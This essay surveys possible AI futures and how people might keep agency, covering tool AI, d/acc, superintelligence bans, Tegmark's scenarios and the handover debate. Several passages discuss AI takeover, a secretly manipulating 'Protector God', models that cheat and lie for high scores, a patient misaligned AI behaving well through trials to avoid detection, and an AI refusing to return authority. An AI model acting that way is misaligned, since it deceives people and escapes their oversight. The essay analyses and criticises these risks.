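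The disagreement depends largely on whether a person using AI can do better than AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like this. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI forecasters have since improved enough to put the prediction about forecasting in doubt.

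The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, objects that there is no reason evolution would have brought people anywhere near the limit of what is possible in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability comes from learning and tools more than from biology, and that AI is one of those tools. This is true of most tools so far, but a tool can make its owner more capable without the owner adding anything to its answers, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

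Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In August 2026, they published two case studies suggesting that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, but stronger models have come out since. Even if AI did improve itself, Narayanan expects the outside world to slow its effects. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs 10 to 15 years of trials on thousands of people.

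*AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but a rush to let AI make high-stakes decisions would be better evidence against it, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the speed of adoption is the thing to watch. They also don't think the future they describe is guaranteed. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is well aligned, and says that preventing it will take policy and politics.

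### Tool AI

Governments and companies could also choose to build AI that isn't suited to running a company. *AI Pathways*, from the non-profit Foresight Institute, describes two such choices and where they might lead by 2035. One is tool AI, which is capable, often narrow in scope, and assists human judgment without acting independently. The institute says that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers based both pathways on expert interviews, and that each is plausible only under certain conditions.

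One of those experts, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, explains in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) where he would set the limit on AI. He describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI that lacks one of these can still be extremely useful. AlphaFold is brilliant at its one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and does nothing on its own initiative. A self-driving car acts by itself but can do little except drive.

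Aguirre would also combine several limited systems into a more powerful one that people can monitor. In Ruth's city, one program might predict which flats will become damp, another might check applications against the rules, and a third might estimate how long each family will wait. Ordinary software would pass the results between them, and a housing officer would decide. If the decision was bad, she could see which program had produced the wrong result and replace only that one.

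People would find this arrangement easier to understand than a single AI that did everything, and their choices would have more effect. It would not necessarily protect their jobs, because if tools let one officer do the work of ten, the city may not need the other nine. Narayanan points out that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But a city with a fixed number of flats can't allocate more of them just because the work takes fewer officers.

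The harder problem is stopping rivals from building something more autonomous. Customers will often pay more for AI that finishes a job than for AI that helps them finish it, and competition works against firms that keep people involved. Turning a tool into an agent also takes little effort. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a company releases a powerful model but withholds the software that would let it act reliably by itself, and outsiders quickly write their own. Programmers wrote similar software within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, although their agents worked poorly.

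Tool AI could therefore survive only if autonomy cost more than it earned. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties, making them pay for any harm even if they had been careful. That might well deter a company with shareholders and insurers, but it would do little to deter a foreign military, so he also wants limits on the computing power that anyone may use.

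### Spreading defensive technology

The Foresight Institute's other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the idea and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). He is enthusiastic about technology but worries that superintelligent AI could bring disaster or irreversibly disempower humans. He therefore wants people to speed up defensive technologies more than those that help people cause harm.

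In practice, this might mean air filters and fast vaccines against engineered diseases, software that is much harder to hack, and AI that people run on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour similar measures. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't always tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but a good email filter blocks a fraudulent message no matter which AI wrote it. Google already uses language models to find faults in open-source software before attackers do.

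A d/acc future would give people more real options. Ruth, for example, could leave a provider that treated her badly. Such a future would also make it harder for one group to take control of everything. But d/acc doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so its supporters have to hope that many well-defended communities could withstand whoever built one.

Whether decentralised communities could defend themselves depends on the relative cost of attack and defence. Suppose it costs $3 to block every $1 of attack, and ten cities have $10 million each to spend. Each city alone can hold off an attacker who spends about $3.3 million, but if they pool their money, they can hold off one who spends about $33 million. Even decentralised defenders may therefore need to work together, and a large shared defence can look to neighbours like preparation for an attack. *Gradual paths to collective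 flourishing* suggests better verification, so that a community could prove it was building only defences.

Spreading AI widely also gives it to attackers. In Decentralised Mayhem, a scenario by Özcan and colleagues, researchers remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model in December 2027, and criminals use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Small firms then have to buy protection from the big AI companies, so the open system ends up giving those companies more power. The scenario is fictional, but nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a movement that releases models to avoid irreversible disempowerment would itself be making decisions it couldn't reverse.

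On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Erkers discusses how Tool AI and d/acc could work together. Limited tools would be safer to give to everyone, and wide ownership would stop a few companies from deciding what the tools may do.

### Could governments ban superintelligence?

Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, while companies keep developing tools. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). It has not become law. One objection, reflected in the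 article's title, is that a list of precursors broad enough to be safe may cover AI that people already use.

In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would affect fewer people, but lawmakers would have trouble defining it. Narayanan points out that self-improvement could mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, as software has done for years. It could also mean AI that replaces the worldwide community of AI researchers. Lawmakers would have to draw a line between these when AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies.

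Enforcement would probably rely on limiting computing power, because training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve. If a treaty capped the computing used for training, and researchers halved the amount needed for a given result every year, then after five years a result that once took the full limit would take one thirty-second of it. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting smaller data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would require increasingly draconian surveillance and unprecedented cooperation between countries.

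A ban would also delay some benefits. Aguirre thinks tools could provide most of them, and Narayanan's point about medical trials supports him, although Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions. If a drug takes two years to design and twelve to test, designing it instantly would bring it forward by only two years. A ban would delay the drug by longer if a superintelligence could also find a safe way to shorten the trials. Even a short delay would be a serious harm to patients who died in the meantime.

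Whoever enforced the ban would gain great power. An agency that inspected every data centre would know what every company and government was building. If the agency's most powerful member secretly trained a forbidden system, nobody else would have anything to match it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also recognised five countries as nuclear powers. A ban on superintelligence could be fairer because no country would have to give one up. Teams of inspectors from rival countries would have good reason to catch one another cheating, and governments could dismiss them. Governments might not be able to dismiss an AI "gatekeeper" built to block rival superintelligences.

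The best feature of a ban on superintelligence is that it can be reversed. A parliament can lift a ban after twenty years if it proves to be a mistake, but people may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. That is a strong objection to controls on what individuals do with their computers, but a weaker one to limits on a few companies whose mistakes could affect everybody. A ban would leave people with more options later, but by itself it wouldn't help those who had already lost their jobs or influence to permitted AI.

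### Ten endings for five scenarios

Özcan and colleagues wrote their five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, in July 2025. The centre's *The future of AI* explains that the scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it. Each scenario has two endings. AI World briefly summarizes all five and describes the Arms Race scenario as secretive competition between the United States and China.

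| Scenario | What happens | Effect on people's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stops improving much by late 2026 | Good if cheap local AI gives people time to adapt; bad if criminals exploit open models |
| Big AI | Three American companies dominate | People keep their votes but lose jobs, or the companies can defy their governments |
| Diplomacy | A frightening incident leads to a pause and international rules | Safer, but a few licensed firms may corner the market, or the agreement may break down |
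| Arms Race | The United States and China treat AI as a matter of national survival | Secrecy leaves citizens little chance to understand or challenge decisions |
| Take-off | AI speeds up its own development | People may be unable to oversee it at all |

The most benign of these futures is A Bright Winter, a version of Plateau. Investors lose interest, AI remains useful but limited, and by 2029 most people regard it as just another tool. Doctors have time to learn how to check its advice. This future depends on AI agents still struggling with long tasks, but Claude Fable 5.2's operating system suggests that the best ones now struggle much less. AI could still stall later, but by then many organisations might have replaced the people who would have had time to adapt.

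In the ending called Silicon Blackmail, the European Union tries to limit how AI companies use data, and the three dominant firms warn that they may have to withdraw their services. European businesses can't manage without those services, so the EU backs down. The firms then make similar threats to individual American states, none of which wants to lose its AI while its neighbours keep theirs. Elections continue and people are still free to criticise the companies, but voters can no longer choose certain laws.

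A company could do this with AI no more capable than today's if its customers had no alternative. Governments could prevent it by acting together or by keeping a second supplier, and neither step requires them to slow AI down.

### Can people refuse AI, and can AI refuse people?

An essay from November 2023, which Imagining the Digital Future published in a collection about life in 2040, describes four scenarios. They differ in whether people can see how AI affects their lives and make choices about it, and in whether AI can recognise and refuse an order that would break the law or violate human rights.

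| | AI can refuse unlawful orders | AI does whatever its operator says |
|---|---|---|
| People can refuse AI | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| People can't refuse AI | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

The essay calls "Careful Choices" the healthiest of the four futures. In "Angel on the King's Shoulder", AI restrains the people in charge, but everyone else has to trust the AI, much as Pettit's poor subjects have to trust their generous ruler. The essay says "And Then It Got Worse" was "depressingly close" to the world of the 2020s.

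The idea that AI should refuse some requests comes from the American armed forces, which train soldiers to recognise and disobey illegal orders. The best-known models now refuse some harmful requests, but an AI may have too little context to identify them. Suppose an official wants to drive a group of tenants out illegally. He could ask one AI to list late payments, another to write stern letters and a third to schedule inspections. A person doing all three jobs would probably notice the plan, but each AI gets only one request, which looks harmless on its own.

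A right to refuse AI also has problems. European data protection law already gives people a limited right not to be subject to important decisions made only by machines. But if an AI could consider Ruth's application today and a human officer would take two years, hardly anyone in her position would wait, and the city could soon conclude that nobody wants the officer. Refusing would be a real option only if the city paid for enough officers to keep the wait short. Refusal also protects a person's private life better than her political influence. Ruth can keep AI out of her own flat, but she can't stop it from drafting the city's budget unless enough other residents object too.

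### What each future needs from other countries

| Future | Must countries cooperate? | Must AI stall? |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a normal technology | Little, except over military AI | No, but high-stakes adoption must stay slow |
| Tool AI | Yes, if autonomous AI gives rivals a large advantage | No |
| d/acc | Not at first, but more if attack is cheaper than defence | No |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | No, because law would hold it back |
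| A Bright Winter | No | Yes |
| Careful Choices | No, for ordinary public services | No |

The futures that need neither cooperation nor a stall in AI progress are the easiest to start. A single city can keep enough housing officers to make refusal practical, limit what its AI is allowed to do, and insist on being able to change suppliers. These steps are worthwhile even if AI improves much more slowly than expected, because they also protect tenants from ordinary software and careless officials.

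These futures are most vulnerable to what happens in other countries. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if relations between competing powers are stable enough for anyone to build the necessary institutions. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage is unlikely to accept slower or less autonomous AI for long.

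To cooperate without trusting one another, countries need a way to detect cheating early enough to respond. This is easier to agree on before any country has a superintelligence to protect. If somebody builds one anyway, a city's officers, audits and second supplier will be of little use unless people can also influence the machine itself.

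## Could people keep a say among machines more capable than they are?

How much people could influence a superintelligence depends on who has the final word when they and the machine disagree. The physicist Max Tegmark imagined twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. The outcomes are easier to compare when grouped by who has the final word.

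People hold final authority in three of the scenarios. In Enslaved God, they confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth. In the 1984 scenario, a surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence, and in Reversion, people return to living much as the Amish do. An AI holds final authority in four others. The Benevolent Dictator openly runs society under strict rules that most people welcome, the Protector God rules in secret, the Gatekeeper only blocks rival superintelligences, and the Zookeeper keeps a few unhappy people around.

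Two scenarios depend on rules about property. In Libertarian Utopia, people and superintelligences live in peace because they respect one another's property. Egalitarian Utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. In the last three scenarios, no people are left to have a say. AI gets rid of them in Conquerors, and in Descendants it replaces them so gracefully that they are proud of it. In Self-destruction, people destroy themselves before anyone builds a superintelligence.

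| | People | A guardian AI | Property rules | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there real options? | Few in 1984 and Reversion; in Enslaved God, whatever the commanders allow | Whatever the AI allows | Many, for anyone with enough income | No |
| Can people understand them? | Best in Reversion | Poorly, and least of all when the AI hides | The rules, yes; the machines' plans, no | No |
| Do choices have effect? | The rulers' choices do | Within limits the AI sets | Over what people own or share | No |
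| Can people reverse it? | Yes, if they can replace the rulers | Only if the AI agrees | Only while the machines respect the rules | No |
| Does this hold for most people? | Only in Reversion | Yes, but all depend on the AI | Yes in Egalitarian Utopia; otherwise mainly for owners | No |

The property scenarios look good in the table but are probably the least stable. In Libertarian Utopia, nobody could force a superintelligence to respect a person's title to her house. Egalitarian Utopia spreads income widely, as shared ownership would, but it has no superintelligence and lasts only if something stops people from building one.

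### Who answered the survey?

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers which of the twelve futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should control it. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published the answers of the first 14,866 people. Their preferences are a poor guide to what the public wants, because they chose to take an online survey linked to a book about AI. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to a self-selected group. The names of the scenarios may also have influenced the answers, since some, such as 1984, have negative associations.

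The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is based on a national survey of 2,000 American adults. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and a majority opposed developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The survey is evidence of public opinion, although the institute campaigns for such limits.

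People who work on AI seem more willing to give up control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports "handover", or entrusting humanity's future to AI. Teslo published the essay he cites only three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so her figure is an informed impression at best.

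### The AI that hides

The Protector God is an AI that makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Suppose Ruth campaigns for a new school and the school opens. She would feel the same whether the AI had nothing to do with it or had changed a few officials' minds because it thought a victory would do her good.

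Her agency depends on what the AI intervenes in. If it intervenes only to stop plagues and nuclear wars, her campaign really changed something, and she has much more than a feeling of control. If it adjusts everything that affects her happiness, her choices take effect only when it agrees with them. Counting its interventions wouldn't settle whether she has agency. Even if it overrode only two of the city's hundred votes, the other ninety-eight took effect because it let them, like people walking through a door that Pettit's doorkeeper has left open.

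Even a very restrained Protector God fails on understanding and reversibility, because people can't understand or dismiss a ruler they don't know about. They might gladly have agreed to protection from plagues, but probably not to permanent deception. Some people would also die to keep the secret, since a world where no child ever became seriously ill would reveal the AI.

To align an AI for this scenario, developers would have to make it care about people yet be willing to deceive all of them forever. They would find it very hard to tell such an AI apart from one that deceived people for its own purposes.

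### The AI that only blocks rivals

The Gatekeeper leaves people much more agency. Its only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People would keep their parliaments and courts, and some human work would still be useful because robots would be slightly less intelligent than humans.

However, the Gatekeeper would decide what was necessary. It would probably monitor every large data centre and might also block brain research that could lead to a rival. Conn expects technological progress to stop for good, so preventing dangerous inventions could also prevent some cures. The Gatekeeper would protect humanity's chance to govern itself but not Ruth's share in governing, so it would do nothing if a general used drones to seize the government, as long as he didn't build a superintelligence.

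Making the Gatekeeper reversible is harder still, because if people can switch it off, a group that wants its own superintelligence will try to do so, and if they can't, any mistake in its goal is permanent. As a compromise, it could stand down after three referendums held ten years apart, but it would then have to judge whether the votes were honest. Its makers would therefore need to align it on politics as well as on its narrow task. They would also take on most of the risk of building a superintelligence in return for a limited service.

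### The superintelligence that obeys

People are most clearly in charge in the Enslaved God scenario, but most of them might have less agency than under the Gatekeeper, because whoever commanded the AI could manage without everyone else's work, taxes and military service. Ruth would be as dependent as before, but on a person instead of a machine.

A committee would be safer than a single commander, provided no member could take over and the public could replace all of them. Its members would also have to keep control of an AI far better than they are at finding ways around restrictions. If they relied on the AI to explain their options, it could influence their orders without disobeying any of them. And if the AI were conscious, people might be enslaving it.

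The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using aligned AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of any that is misaligned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), replies that even this would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one.

### Dean Ball's "The Silent Consensus"

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks much of his industry has quietly accepted that people will lose control. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay OpenAI published as his personal view, he describes a version of gradual disempowerment in which companies run by AI outcompete those run by people, and human primacy ends without a rebellion. Ball says people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, although many don't think it is good.

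He rejects both the outcome and the sense of inevitability. He also considers it a form of denial to take comfort in the idea that AI lacks "genuine understanding". He argues that people's standing never depended on being the cleverest. A citizen doesn't lose her rights because her neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why she should lose them because a machine does. In his view, people have a claim to run the world because they built civilisation and developed its morality and law.

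This is a good argument that people *should* keep authority, but it doesn't show that they *could*. We already accept that someone with severe dementia keeps her rights even though almost everyone around her can reason better. But she keeps them in practice because people who could ignore her rights choose to enforce them. Similarly, Ball's citizen is safe from her clever neighbour because the neighbour can't overpower the police, but a superintelligence might be able to.

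The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises the moral argument too. It says that being human is not enough to justify primacy, and that Ball should have appealed to people's capacity for virtue. But rights that depended on virtue would be easier to take away, because someone would have to judge who had enough of it. The essay's other criticism is stronger. By its account, Ball's remedies include restricting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, which would leave everyone else with little power.

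Ball does offer some evidence that people could keep authority. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that believers in the consensus would have expected much more unemployment by now if they had known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do. He is probably right, but so far employers have had only AI that still needs people. He also conceded that many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window" if autonomous companies begin to beat human ones. This is a large concession because his essay is about that case.

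It is also unclear who would act on his refusal. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, where Ball is a board member, quotes an earlier essay in which he argued that no "we" decides where technology goes. He now adds that people are collectively the world's main actor even though nobody controls it. But a group can be unable to stop what it causes, as when drivers create a traffic jam. His refusal may still help, because people who think an outcome is inevitable have little reason to work against it.

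### Do AI companies have another plan?

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports a dispute among AI leaders over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that he had never supported them doing so. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

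Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs people and AI that completes whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He rejects the first and has mixed views on the second. The distinction is useful, but AI that completes enough tasks can end up governing. If AI drafts a city's budget, allocates its flats and hears the appeals, the mayor may have little left to decide.

Williams doesn't believe the denial, and *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that real democratic control would begin with deciding whether to build such AI at all. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's public statements consistent, but argues that AI companies know handover is unpopular and unsatisfactory and have no stable alternative to it. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not building superintelligence.

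### The case for letting AI govern

Scott Alexander gives the best statement of the opposing view in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He distinguishes handover from successionism, the belief that AI should replace people or override their interests, which he calls very bad. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think aligned AI might serve them better than human rulers would. He thinks the state exists to help people achieve their own goals by providing services such as public order and redistribution. He argues that if we would let robots collect the rubbish because they did it better, we should let them make laws for the same reason.

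Rubbish collectors do their job properly partly because the city can replace them. Voters can dismiss a president too. People would still have the final word over a superintelligent legislator if they could dismiss it, but without that power they would have no way to make it keep serving them.

Alexander's stronger argument is that human control could be worse. Once rulers no longer need workers and soldiers, a few people could seize power permanently, so defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt.

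This argument depends on whether the yearly risk of keeping human control falls over time, as some invented numbers show. Suppose handing control to an AI carries a single 30% risk of permanent disaster, while keeping obedient AI in human hands carries a 1% risk each year that someone seizes permanent control. After 36 years, human control would be the riskier choice, because 1 − 0.99³⁶ is just over 30%. After a century, its total risk would be 63%. But if better institutions made the yearly risk 4% smaller each year, from 1% to 0.96% and so on, the total would never exceed about 22%. People can keep improving their institutions while they have control, but they couldn't correct a permanent handover that went wrong.

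The risk of handover also depends on how well anyone can check the AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Alexander's five versions of handover from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the God version, once people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts that people could ever establish that the AI is fully aligned, and asks when most of humanity would have consented.

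The current evidence supports her doubt. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. Alexander's argument assumes aligned AI, so it gives no reason to hand over control before alignment is much more reliable.

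Even the weakest version deserves caution, because a guardian strong enough to remove a tyrant can also remove a government it merely dislikes. The name "Kemalist AI" suggests an AI that would intervene only to protect the constitution. It recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic. The army overthrew an elected government in 1960, and the new regime hanged the prime minister the following year.

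### What would people do in a solved world?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give people's lives purpose if handover went well and they no longer needed to do anything. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, where machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, where effort outside work becomes unnecessary too. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a pill instead, and a robot could be faster and more patient than a parent at teaching a child to read.

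Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. Ruth could enjoy herself, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. She could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they insist on using a club to get the ball into the hole. And some purposes depend on other people and traditions in ways that rule out a substitute. She can't send a robot to tend her father's grave if she promised him that she would do it, or to a friend's play if he wants her to come.

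This is a persuasive reply to the fear that life would be empty. It also preserves a small kind of relevance, because her friend needs her in particular. But being needed by him gives her hardly any bargaining power, since disappointing him won't stop the city from demolishing her street. *Deep Utopia* largely assumes that people have solved the political problems, so it is a much better guide to purpose than to collective agency.

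Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987, imagine a comfortable society in which superintelligent machines called Minds are in charge and run the spaceships and artificial worlds. People live for centuries without money or much illness, change their bodies as they like, and can leave whenever they want. They also vote on some large questions, including whether to go to war, and a faction that opposed one war broke away. People in the Culture have far more agency in private life than Ruth does, and somewhat more in politics.

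But the Culture's citizens couldn't run it without the Minds, and its agents sometimes manipulate people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine blackmails a bored champion into a mission that helps bring down a distant empire, and he never learns how much of it others arranged. The Culture does well on options and on how widely people enjoy them, but badly on reversibility, because the population can't take over from the Minds, even though any one person can leave. People depend on the Minds' goodwill, much as the disabled woman in Sen's example depends on her volunteers. The novels aren't evidence that such goodwill would last, since Banks could decide that it did.

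### An AI delegate for each person

Another way to preserve influence would be to give everyone an AI that represents only them. Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two that run everything. Ruth's AI could negotiate with the city for a different flat, read every clause of the contract, and find other tenants willing to join her complaint.

Ruth's delegate, like any AI adviser, would have little to bargain with once the city needed nothing from her. A landlord whose delegate had the computing power to examine a thousand times as many strategies might also win most disputes.

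Each delegate would have to be loyal to its user, even against the company that made it, and honest enough to tell her when she was wrong. It would also have to obey the law, or it could help her commit crimes. Several independent suppliers would be safer than one, as with AI for the armed forces.

### Could people improve themselves to keep up?

Human enhancement would narrow the gap with machines by making people more capable. It could mean drugs or genetic changes that improve the brain, or an implant that connects it to AI. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes a 2017 essay in which Sam Altman guessed that people would either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer, or find a way to merge with it successfully.

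Improving the brain would be slow. New treatments need long trials, and a child with better genes would take about twenty years to grow up, while AI can improve greatly in a year. An implant might keep pace, but mostly because its machine part would improve. Suppose Ruth's brain and her implant each do half of her thinking at first, and the implant's capacity doubles every year. After ten years, her brain would do about 0.1% of the total.

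She could still be in charge if the implant served her goals, but making sure it did is another version of the alignment problem. The implant would have to help her pursue her aims without gradually changing them, and she might be unable to tell if it failed. Enhancement also has to remain a choice. If employers hired only enhanced people, anyone who refused would be shut out of those jobs. And if a person could copy her uploaded mind a million times, elections would need a new rule about who gets a vote.

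### Places and decisions reserved for people

People could keep some territory or some decisions for themselves instead of keeping up with AI. A human jurisdiction might be a region where AI can't own land or hold office, or a subject that only people can decide on in every region, such as criminal punishment or changes to the constitution.

Less powerful communities have sometimes kept control of their own affairs. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish couldn't have forced the country to allow this, but its courts were willing to protect them, and the exemption put very little burden on everyone else.

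Native American reservations show what can happen when outsiders want more. From 1887, the United States divided many reservations into private plots and sold much of the remaining land. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break its treaties with the tribes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. This loss is also a problem for Ball's argument, since the tribes had an excellent claim based on their past.

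A human jurisdiction would therefore need AI outside it to respect its borders even when its land or energy became valuable. The AI would also have to avoid controlling the jurisdiction indirectly, for example by buying its newspapers, polluting its water or choosing the options its parliament considered. Respecting a border may be easier to specify than serving everyone's interests, but the AI would have to keep respecting it for centuries. And reserving a region wouldn't preserve most people's agency if they lived elsewhere.

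### Handing over slowly, with a way back

People could also transfer authority in stages, keeping the right to take it back. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's year-by-year plan through 2040. The plan depends on the United States and China setting up a joint regulatory system, because neither can control the pace of AI while racing the other. More time would let researchers improve alignment and let voters see what early transfers had done.

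However, a successful trial would be weaker evidence of alignment than it looks. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that an AI is aligned, a 25% chance that it is misaligned and impatient, and a 25% chance that it is misaligned and patient. During a ten-year trial, an impatient AI has an 80% chance of revealing its misalignment, but a patient one always behaves well. If the AI behaves well throughout, the probability that it is aligned rises from 50% to 62.5%. Even an endless trial couldn't raise it above about 67%, because behaviour alone would never distinguish a patient AI from an aligned one. To do better, researchers would need to understand the AI's goals by examining its internal workings, or find situations in which it couldn't tell that waiting would benefit it.

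Reversible handover also needs an AI that gives authority back when people ask, even when it is confident that they are making a mistake. An AI that aimed only for good results for people might refuse for their own good. The right to take authority back would also need safeguards so that a few officials could not use it to seize control.

The order in which people hand decisions to AI also matters. If an AI that runs the buses misbehaves, the city can bring back the old timetable, so people could sensibly start with decisions like that. An AI that commands the army might be able to refuse to give up control, so people should hand over military command last, if at all. Christiano thinks people should slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when it matters most.
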